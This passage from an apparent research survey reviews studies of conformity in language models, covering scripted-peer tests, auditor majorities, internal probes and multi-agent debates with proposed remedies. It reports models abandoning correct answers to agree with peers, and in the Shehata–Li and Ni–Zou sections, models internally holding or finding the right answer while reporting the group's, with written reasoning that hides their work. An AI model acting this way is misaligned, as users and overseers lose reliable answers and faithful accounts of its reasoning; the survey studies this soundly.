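*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest set of comparisons, with 23 open models tested against up to four peers. A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8 percent of right answers on MMLU, 54.8 percent on the difficult science questions of GPQA, and 71.0 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without answer options. The changes weren't just random, since between 84 and 89 percent of the abandoned answers changed to the peers' answer.

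Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the calculation using only right answers that the model had kept when one peer disagreed. The rates fell to 14.7 percent on MMLU and 34.4 percent on GPQA. This filter also removes some answers that a model knew but gave up easily, so on each benchmark the rate for answers that models knew probably lies between the original and filtered rates.

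The rate for individual models on MMLU ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent. It was unrelated to model size, although Weng and colleagues had found that larger models were more independent. The subject mattered a great deal, and models followed a wrong group more readily in subjects where they were less accurate.

On MMLU, one wrong peer overturned 11.2 percent of right answers, about half as many as four did. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated the answer (18.6 percent against 22.8), while peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive (24.9 percent). One dissenter with the right answer brought the rate down to 15.3 percent. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this drop to what the dissenter said, not to the loss of unanimity. Asch's subjects, by contrast, also resisted the majority better when a dissenter gave a different wrong answer.

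Giving peers job titles made models more likely to adopt their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Qu and colleagues gave some of the scripted peers labels such as "research director" and had the others contradict them. As the number of titled peers grew from one to five, the rate at which models switched to their answer rose by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

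Most of these models are small, but recent frontier models follow peers too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times, to show which words it favoured. It then chose between pairs of words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

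If the group's word was one that the model sometimes used itself, ten participants raised that word's share by an average of 49 percentage points, with a range across models from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never used the word, the rise was 30 points when its meaning was close and zero when its meaning was far off. Going from five participants to ten made little difference, much as Asch found that opponents after the third added little.

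These sentences have no single right answer, so the shifts aren't errors, but they suggest that a capable model is most at risk when a wrong answer is tempting, which is also when its peers are most likely to make the same mistake.

### Remedies that also block corrections

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies with some success. Instructing the models to be independent thinkers raised the share of right answers that survived both the Trust and the Doubt protocol from 28.6 to 40.0 percent for Llama3-70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 percent for Qwen2-72B. Asking them to double-check raised Llama's share to 68.5 percent but left Qwen's almost unchanged, and Qwen then followed trusted peers into an error in 45.0 percent of cases, up from 30.5. The independence instruction also made both models accept fewer right answers from their peers, a drawback that this score doesn't measure.

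Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow unanimous peers, whether the peers were right or wrong. The share of right answers lost to wrong peers fell from 63.9 to 36.5 percent, but the share of wrong answers corrected by right peers also fell, from 52.7 to 32.5 percent. Asking models to reflect after hearing the peers had a similar effect, with 41.2 percent of right answers lost and 33.4 percent of wrong ones corrected.

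The two prompts seem to fail for different reasons. A model that has reasoned step by step still has its own argument in its context when it reads the peers' answers. If that argument is wrong, the model tends to stay with it. When the peers unanimously gave the right answer, reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that models kept from 27.4 to 50.3 percent. Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answer. It undid 47.9 percent of harmful revisions and 29.8 percent of beneficial ones, so it was somewhat selective but still discarded many good corrections.

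Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off on a larger scale. For each of six remedies, including those from BenchForm, they recorded how many right answers models kept when their peers were wrong and how many corrections they accepted when their peers were right. On each dataset, the results for five of the remedies and for no remedy fell close to a single line, and the remedies that saved more right answers also blocked more corrections. On MMLU, reflection saved 7.9 points of right answers but lost 15.3 points of corrections. At that rate, reflection produces a net gain in right answers only if the model is right against a wrong group about twice as often as it is wrong against a right one.

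Their sixth remedy, working through the question before answering, did better in the MMLU subjects where these models could reliably work out the answer. There it saved 7.2 points of right answers and added 9.6 points of corrections. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it improved one but worsened the other. This fits Laughlin's idea of demonstrable answers, since a model that can derive the answer can check the group's answer against it. Qu and colleagues' models were smaller and had already argued for their first answer, which may be why reasoning didn't help them in the same way.

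Hu (2026) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a selective remedy is hard to build for a logical reason. A revision can be harmful only if the first answer was right. To block harmful revisions and allow beneficial ones, a filter has to determine whether the first answer was right, and a model that could do this reliably would hardly need the filter.

Hu measured how well models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to the options, and their internal activity indicated whether their first answers were right. Given one right and one wrong first answer, the best of these signals ranked the right one higher between 64 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Guessing would give 50 percent. Hu also altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with being right. This changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial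 revisions rose and fell together.

An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy if harmful revisions are common enough. The limit also applies only to information the model already has. With a new calculation or document, the model can distinguish right first answers from wrong ones much better.

### A majority that exists only as an announcement

A prompt can stage a majority by reporting that peers agree, without quoting their answers. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that a team of named AI auditors would check their work. With two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had already agreed on an ID code, which was wrong. To find the right code, the model had to follow three linked facts through a text full of irrelevant log entries. The wrong code also appeared as a preliminary guess in every version of the task, including the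 one without auditors.

The researchers, at the University of Waterloo, ran 22,500 trials on three models. They took background text, but not questions, from three well-known benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Background text | No auditors | One auditor, no stated view | Two, agreed on the wrong code | Five, agreed on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
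| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench (software issues) | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA (assistant tasks) | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | MultiChallenge (long chats) | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MultiChallenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
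| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MultiChallenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

In psychology, the bystander effect is people's tendency to do less when others who could act are present. The name doesn't fit these results very well, because the presence of one auditor made little difference in eight of the nine rows, and the large drops came with the announced agreement. The exception is GPT-5.4 with the chat transcripts. Its accuracy fell to 25 percent with a single auditor who had endorsed nothing. It adopted the wrong code in only 7 percent of those trials, so most of its failures, though a serious problem, were not conformity.

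Accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with five, so adding auditors didn't steadily lower it. Shehata and Li changed the mix of auditor brands along with the number, so their data don't show the effect of group size alone.

They also argue that GPT-5.4 often found the right answer but reported the group's instead. There is suggestive evidence for this from the software texts with two auditors, where another model rated GPT-5.4's written reasoning 3.4 on a scale up to 5 for its use of the relevant evidence, although only 23 percent of its answers were right. But with the GAIA texts, GPT-5.4 scored about 1 on the same scale when it worked alone and got every answer right, so its written reasoning there shows very little of what it worked out.

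The auditors were never right, so the experiment can't show what a model gains by listening to them. Claude's steadiness is impressive, but a model that ignored every auditor would have produced the same figures.

### What a model still represents after it gives in

When a person gives in to a group, psychologists ask whether they changed their mind or only what they said. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for a comparable difference inside language models, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions, and then to Madrid.

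The researchers used only facts that a model knew, meaning it could complete each half of the chain and the whole chain. This left 3 to 9 percent of a large collection, depending on the model. The model first completed the statement alone. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which belongs to a different fact with Italy as its middle step. Just before the model answered again, Ni and Zou checked its internal activity for signs of Spain.

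To do this, they used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in dozens of successive layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, but only the last layer's numbers determine the next word. The lens uses a body of ordinary text to estimate how changes in an earlier layer's numbers usually affect the model's output. It then uses that estimate to convert the layer's numbers into a ranking of every word in the vocabulary. A high rank means that the numbers tend to push the model towards using that word, even if the word never appears.

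Ni and Zou's score is the rate at which the middle step ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 words and word fragments, minus the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0.85 means that the rate for "Spain" was 85 percentage points higher than the rate for the unrelated place.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score after giving in, visible | Score after giving in, hidden |
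|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

After giving in to the majority, three of the four models often still represented the fact that was the middle step to their first answer. The strongest result, for Qwen3.5-4B, rests on only 54 cases because that model rarely gave in. Llama gave in nearly every time and showed almost no trace of that fact while its earlier answer was visible.

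The hidden condition replaced the model's first answer in the conversation with a note that it had submitted one, and changed nothing else. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in on 89 percent of questions, up from 8 percent when its first answer was shown. Its resistance apparently depended on that answer being visible. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people who wrote down an answer were harder to sway. Hiding the answer made Llama give in less often, so showing models their earlier answers isn't a dependable remedy. Every first answer in this experiment was right, so Ni and Zou couldn't test whether a visible answer would make models hold to their mistakes just as strongly.

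None of this proves that a model still believed its first answer. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and a model may connect that with Spain whatever answer it then gives. The middle step remained detectable in all four models when the first answer was hidden, so a model can work it out again from the question without having retained it. A low score doesn't prove a change of mind either. When a coordinator ordered the models to report a particular answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the others, although the order gave them no reason to change their minds.

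Ni and Zou also tested whether the middle step could still influence the answer. They strengthened the pattern for "Spain" in models that had given in. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they strengthened the pattern for an unrelated place. Strengthening the "Spain" pattern had no effect in Gemma and Llama. They picked the best strength after seeing the results, so the Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high.

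Several other parts of the project failed. Ni and Zou first tried to read a model's preferred multiple-choice letter directly. When they tested this on models told to report a different letter from their own, the method never ranked the model's own letter first in 1,000 cases. They also let three copies of a model debate freely and tried counting the answers that the lens detected instead of the answers the models gave. In the first round of discussion, the detected answers were no more accurate than the stated ones for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 71 percent for the detected answers and 76 percent for the stated answers. Researchers may be able to use the lens to notice shallow agreement, but so far it hasn't improved how groups vote.

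### Where scripted peers differ from real ones

Scripted peers usually give no reasons. When Hussain and Nielbo added one-line reasons, a wrong group's influence rose by only about two points. But a member of a real group can show its working, and a model can check it. In Du and colleagues' treasure-chest example, an agent changed its answer after reading another's calculation. A test that shows only answer letters or vote counts can't measure how often this happens.

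Scripted peers can't change their minds. In Trouche and colleagues' puzzle experiment, lone students with the right answer persuaded their whole group. A model that starts with the right answer among scripted peers can at best keep it, so the test measures how often discussion makes the model give up a right answer, but not how often the model might have corrected others.

Finally, scripted peers are wrong far more often than real ones. To measure harmful revision, the researcher scripts every peer to give a wrong answer to each question that the model got right. In real groups, a unanimous majority is usually right, even when its members' errors are correlated.

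At Qu and colleagues' rates, whether a model gains by revising its answers depends on how often the group is right. Suppose a unanimous group disagrees with a model on 100 questions and one side is right on each. If the group is right on 50 of them, the model gains about 26 right answers by revising and loses about 31. If the group is right on 80, it gains about 41 and loses about 13. The model breaks even when the group is right in 55 percent of these disagreements, so a model that looks dangerously compliant in a staged test could still do better by listening to its peers. This is partly why compliance looks less harmful in live debates.

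## Live debates: what agents gain and lose by hearing one another

In a live debate, unlike a test with scripted peers, an agent with the right answer can persuade the others as well as give in to them. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, Choi and colleagues gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks and compared their vote before discussion with their votes after two, three and five rounds. The table shows the average percentage of right answers when every agent read all the others' responses.

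| Model | One agent | Vote, no discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

For Llama, voting scored ten points higher than a single agent, and two rounds of debate scored three points lower than voting. For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate comes mostly from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76. On the other six benchmarks, voting and two rounds of debate both averaged about 73 percent, against 70.5 for a single agent. Debate sometimes did better than voting. When the researchers gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2 percent on medical exam questions and voting scored 82.4.

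### Why discussion can leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally. In each round it reads all the answers, including its own, and adds one to the tally for each. If pₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round t, then

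E[pₜ | tallies after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁

The left side is the agent's expected belief after the next round, and it equals the agent's current belief. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls even though the expected change from each bet is zero.

Suppose each of five agents has a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60 percent. On average, three of the five will give the right answer in the next round, which makes the tally 9 to 6 and leaves belief at 60 percent. If four give it, belief rises to 67 percent, and if only two do, belief falls to 53 percent. Discussion can therefore change the agents' beliefs, but on average it doesn't bring them closer to the right answer.

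The formula assumes that an agent's peers believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the agent does. It also assumes that agents only count answers, so an answer backed by a sound argument counts no more than one backed by a bad argument. The model therefore leaves out what happened in Trouche and colleagues' puzzle groups, where one student with a good argument persuaded everyone else. But it described small language models fairly well, since the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round.

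Discussion can make the vote worse even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68 percent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing their accuracy, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time. Lost independence doesn't fully explain the Qwen agents' results on arithmetic, though. They scored 67 percent after five rounds, well below the 81 percent of a single agent, so some of them probably became less accurate.

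To see how much a better debate could gain, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing any right answer. Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent, six points above the vote without discussion. That ceiling is generous because agents with wrong answers could try again every round, and the rule kept any right answer they reached, even by a lucky guess. The researchers also tested two rules that don't need the answer key. Under one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority, and under the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both rules improved the debate, but their best average was 76.3 percent, slightly below the vote without discussion. Both also favour the majority by design, so they can't protect a correct minority.

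### How many answers change without any peers

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each agent then answered again in three tests, always starting from its first answer. In the first test it reconsidered alone, in the second it saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

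| | First answers | Reconsidered alone | Saw peers' answers | Saw answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents changing their answer, disputed questions | – | 37.0% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy of individual agents, disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy of the vote, all questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

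(A token is a word or part of a word, and developers usually pay by the token.)

In the first test, with no peers present, agents changed their answers in 37 percent of the 5,200 combinations of agent and question. A study without this test would have attributed those changes to the peers too. In 960 (29.3 percent) of the other 3,277 combinations, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. In another 487, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after also seeing the reasoning.

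| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When agents saw only their peers' answers, slightly more of them switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Among the agents that kept their answers at that stage, seeing the peers' reasoning led slightly more to switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These agents were a selected group, since the ones that were easiest to correct had already switched.

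Peer reasoning raised individual agents' accuracy on disputed questions by 3.7 points more than reconsidering alone did, but the group's vote was 77.35 percent accurate either way. The vote was right on 107 questions only after full debate, and on another 107 only after reconsidering alone. A fourth right answer doesn't change the vote when three agents are already right, and a second right answer usually doesn't help when three agents started with the same wrong one. Full debate also used 57 percent more tokens than reconsidering alone.

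The 37 percent depends on the wording of the request as well as on the model. On GPQA Diamond, asking GPT-4o to "reconsider" changed 16.7 percent of its answers, while asking it to answer again changed 8.8 percent. When GPT-4o answered the same questions three times with its deliberate randomness switched off, 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers still differed. Some of the 960 agents that seemed to follow their peers would therefore probably have changed their answers if they had simply been asked a second time.

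Other models behaved very differently. When working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 percent after seeing its peers' answers, so its answers were more stable with peers than without them.

### How little one right voice achieves

Hao and colleagues then controlled how many peers were right. They took 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. They showed the agent four peers' answers without their reasons.

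| Right peers out of four | Agents ending with the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When one peer was right and three agreed on a wrong answer, the right peer raised the agent's accuracy by only 8.4 points. With two peers on each side, accuracy rose by another 47 points. The agent then chose the right answer more than half the time, so it had some ability to recognise it, but three peers agreeing on a wrong answer were usually enough to override that ability.

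The live debates show both majority correction and correct minority dissent. The next table covers agents that kept their first answer when they reconsidered alone, grouped by how many of their four peers had given the same answer. It includes wrong agents only if at least one peer was right.

| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Right answers lost, answers only | Wrong answers corrected, answers only | Right answers lost, with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected, with reasoning |
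|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

Of 98 agents that were alone in having the right answer, 67 gave it up after seeing the others' answers, and 94 did so after also reading their reasoning. When four agents shared a wrong answer and one was right, each of the four had a 19 percent chance of switching to the right answer after seeing the answers, and a 15 percent chance after also reading the reasoning (bottom row). At least two of them had to switch for the right answer to win. Exchanging reasoning therefore hurt the correct minority on both measures, although it should help a correct minority most.

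This may be partly because wrong agents can also give persuasive reasons. Hao and colleagues chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. They told the model that it had previously given the right answer, which was true in about half the cases, and then showed it a single peer's wrong answer in one of four forms. They repeated the test with two other models.

| What the wrong peer gave | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
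|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages are the shares of agents that adopted the wrong answer. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt it and DeepSeek less likely, but plausible reasoning about the actual question misled all three models most. These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce because the researchers selected the cases. They still suggest that scripted tests with bare answers or one-line reasons underestimate how persuasive a mistaken peer can be.

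### Which agents give in

Support from other agents also matters in groups of different models. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten kinds of three-member groups made up of GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Across three benchmarks, agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with them, and each agent that did agree made this less likely. Asch's human subjects were also much better at resisting a wrong majority when they had an ally.

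After two rounds of debate, all ten types of group scored lower on CommonsenseQA than they had by voting beforehand. Seven scored lower on MMLU, but six scored higher on the maths problems of GSM8K. Many of the changes were only a point or two, within the margin of error. The largest was a fall from 40 to 28 percent on MMLU in groups of one Llama and two Mistrals. Llama alone scored 55.6 percent, so using it without the two weaker models would have been far better.

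Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each right answer, hoping to make them less likely to agree just for the sake of agreeing. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. However, Wynn and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues found that agents change many answers even without peers, so social influence probably explains only part of these losses.

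A group's success also depends on whether members of a wrong majority can recognise a better answer. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. They discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answer for that character.

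Agents that started in a right majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. Of the agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 percent in one of its teams. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so correct minorities often persisted. Members of a wrong majority seldom changed to the right answer, but those changes had the strongest association with solving the puzzle.

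Debate seemed to help a lot on these puzzles. Groups solved 17.3 percent of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69.3 percent afterwards, and their success on eight-character puzzles rose from 3.3 to 36.0 percent. A benefit from debate is plausible because an agent can check a proposed solution against what the characters said, as Laughlin's account of demonstrable answers requires. But agents also had to work through the puzzle one character at a time during the discussion, and some of the improvement may come from this careful rethinking. Wu and colleagues had no comparison group that did the same without hearing peers. A stronger model could also settle ties in the final vote, which may explain some of the groups' gain.

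*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did include such a comparison. Teams of ten copies of one small model answered hard questions and then revised their answers twice. In one condition each agent read the reasoning of the other nine, and in another it saw only its own previous answer. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of difficult MMLU subjects. The first two columns of figures show the accuracy of the final vote, and the last two show how often individual agents changed right answers to wrong ones and corrected wrong ones during debate.

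| Benchmark and model | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
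| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six cases, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens. Ministral's result on GSM-Hard was by far the worst. In 100 of its 300 attempts, the team got the question right by revising alone but wrong by debating. At least one agent had started with the right answer in 96 percent of those 100 attempts, and in 56 percent debate overturned a majority that had started with the right answer.

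Qwen's agents abandoned right answers only slightly more often in debate than when revising alone. On GSM-Hard, they lost 6.9 percent of their right answers per round in debate, compared with 6.2 percent alone. A larger version with 32 billion parameters lost none in debate but still scored 58.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for revising alone. After the debate, at least one of its ten agents had the right answer on 59.9 percent of questions, compared with 70.0 percent when they worked separately. Hearing one another apparently kept these agents from finding right answers that some of them would have reached alone. A count of harmful revisions doesn't include these missed answers, because no agent changed a right answer to a wrong one.

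Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity, partly because many teams contained a right answer that didn't win the vote. These losing answers are weak evidence for that explanation. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen teams left a right answer unused on 13.7 percent of questions when the agents debated, but on 21.0 percent when each agent revised alone. Some of the unused answers are probably lucky guesses, which happen whether or not the agents talk.

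Their tests also show that a technical limit can easily be mistaken for social pressure. When responses were limited to 350 tokens, Ministral seemed to do 26 points worse on MMLU-Hard in debate than alone. Most of that gap came from responses that were cut off before the answer, and it shrank to 3.3 points with a higher limit.

### Why scripted and live peers seem to point in opposite directions

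In Qu and colleagues' scripted tests, wrong majorities did more harm than right ones did good, but Hao and colleagues found the opposite in live debates. Where a right peer was available, agents who saw their peers' answers corrected 33.1 percent of their own wrong answers and abandoned 24.4 percent of their right ones. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the rates were 40.4 and 32.1 percent. The correction rate was a little over eight points higher in both cases. These figures are adjusted for the number of peers who shared each agent's first answer.

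Much of the difference comes from which agents each study counts. An agent with scripted right peers always hears the right answer. In the live groups, 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents that had kept their answer when alone had no right peer to learn from, and Hao and colleagues left them out of this comparison. Leaving them out makes sense for judging whether agents use a right answer when they hear one, but predicting the overall effect of a debate requires counting them. With them included, peers' answers corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at nearly the same rate (19.3 and 20.1 percent).

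The degree of opposition differs too. Qu and colleagues' subjects faced six peers who all disagreed with them, while most agents in the live debates had at least one supporter. Among live agents with no supporters, the pattern reverses to match the scripted result. They lost 68.4 percent of their right answers and corrected only 60.1 percent of their wrong ones, or 95.9 and 75.8 percent with reasoning. The smaller gap could be chance, since only 98 of these agents were right. The larger gap is less likely to be chance, but it may arise partly because a wrong agent with no supporters could face one right peer and three who agreed on a different mistake. It could then follow the majority and still be wrong.

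The two studies also use different baselines. In Hu and Qu's scripted experiment, the gap between harm and benefit almost disappeared when a request to double-check replaced the mixed group. Hao and colleagues first removed every answer that changed when the agent reconsidered alone. A right answer that remains after this step is less likely to be a lucky guess, so the agent may have better grounds for keeping it.

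The scripted tests used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the live result comes mainly from GPT-4o. When Hao and colleagues repeated their debates on the same benchmark with two other models, peers' answers produced 40 corrections and 39 losses for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 39 corrections and 37 losses for Qwen3-Plus. The eight-point advantage therefore does not hold for live debate in general. The more consistent result is that an agent with no allies will probably give up a right answer, while one with allies is more likely to correct a mistake than to lose a right answer.

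### Resisting everyone, or choosing whom to hear

A simple remedy is to tell agents to think independently. Hao and colleagues first tested this on the agents it seemed most likely to help. They used the answer key to pick agents that were right, had kept their answer when alone, and seemed likely to follow wrong peers. In this group, the instruction cut harmful conformity by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

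In practice the correct answers aren't known, so they also trained a program to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, and gave the instruction to the fifth it rated most likely to do so. Given one agent that would adopt a peer's answer and one that wouldn't, the program ranked the first higher 80 percent of the time. A version trained to predict harmful changes ranked pairs correctly only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

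| Change among the fifth of agents that received the instruction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers lost to peers | −1.4 |
| Wrong answers corrected by peers | −2.1 |
| Wrong answers exchanged for other wrong ones | −5.5 |
| Accuracy | −0.8 (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.0) |

The instruction made agents resist both good and bad influence, as the remedies in the scripted tests did. Most of the changes it prevented were from one wrong answer to another, so preventing them did not affect accuracy.

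A more selective approach is to control which peers each agent hears. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, built a system called DEAR that chooses these peers after every round. It measures how similar the agents' conclusions and lines of reasoning are, and passes the results to two small trained programs. The first decides, for each pair of agents, whether one will see the other's response in the next round. The second adjusts the randomness of each agent's next response. Unlike rules that choose an answer after the debate, DEAR can hide the majority's answers from an agent before it gives in to them.

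DEAR needs training questions with known answers, because its two programs earn a reward only when the group's final answer is right. Training doesn't change the language models. For the open model Qwen3-8B, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the programs on GSM8K for mathematics and on a set of school science questions for general question answering, then used the programs on other benchmarks without further labels. For two of the commercial models, they used only 200 training questions per field. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for groups of three agents.

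| Model | Maths, vote | Maths, debate | Maths, DEAR | Other questions, vote | Other questions, debate | Other questions, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.2 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5 | 56.9 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 49.3 | 62.6 | – | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 51.1 | 58.4 | – | 72.0 | 78.7 |

DEAR beat ordinary debate by 5 to 13 points and, with Qwen3-8B on mathematics, used about a third as many tokens. The gains were largest on unfamiliar questions. On GSM8K itself, where every method scored above 90 percent, DEAR scored 94.0 percent and ordinary debate 93.5 percent. On GSM-Hard, DEAR led by 12 points. Some of the other comparisons used few questions. One used 30 from a mathematics competition, and the tests of commercial models used 100 from each of most benchmarks.

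These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from protecting correct minorities. DEAR might also have helped wrong agents find better peers, or chosen better randomness settings. Its programs receive data on how much the agents resemble one another, but nothing that directly indicates who is right, so they can only learn which patterns of agreement tend to lead to good results. Those patterns could change with a different group of models or kind of task.

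Choosing peers seemed to matter. Accuracy fell when the researchers let every agent hear all the others, and it also fell when they let no agent hear any other. The second comparison matters more, because Hao and colleagues' debates did no better than agents reconsidering alone. With DEAR, hearing selected peers was better than hearing none, at least on questions similar enough to those in its training.

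## When only one member knows: hidden profiles and experts in teams

An agent in a debate can learn the right answer from a peer who already has it, but in a hidden profile there may be no such peer, because each member has only part of the evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) present HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the published version of their hidden-profile study.

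In one task, four agents are in charge of evacuating a village after heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school, which lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

Each agent also has one private fact. Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge, and agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

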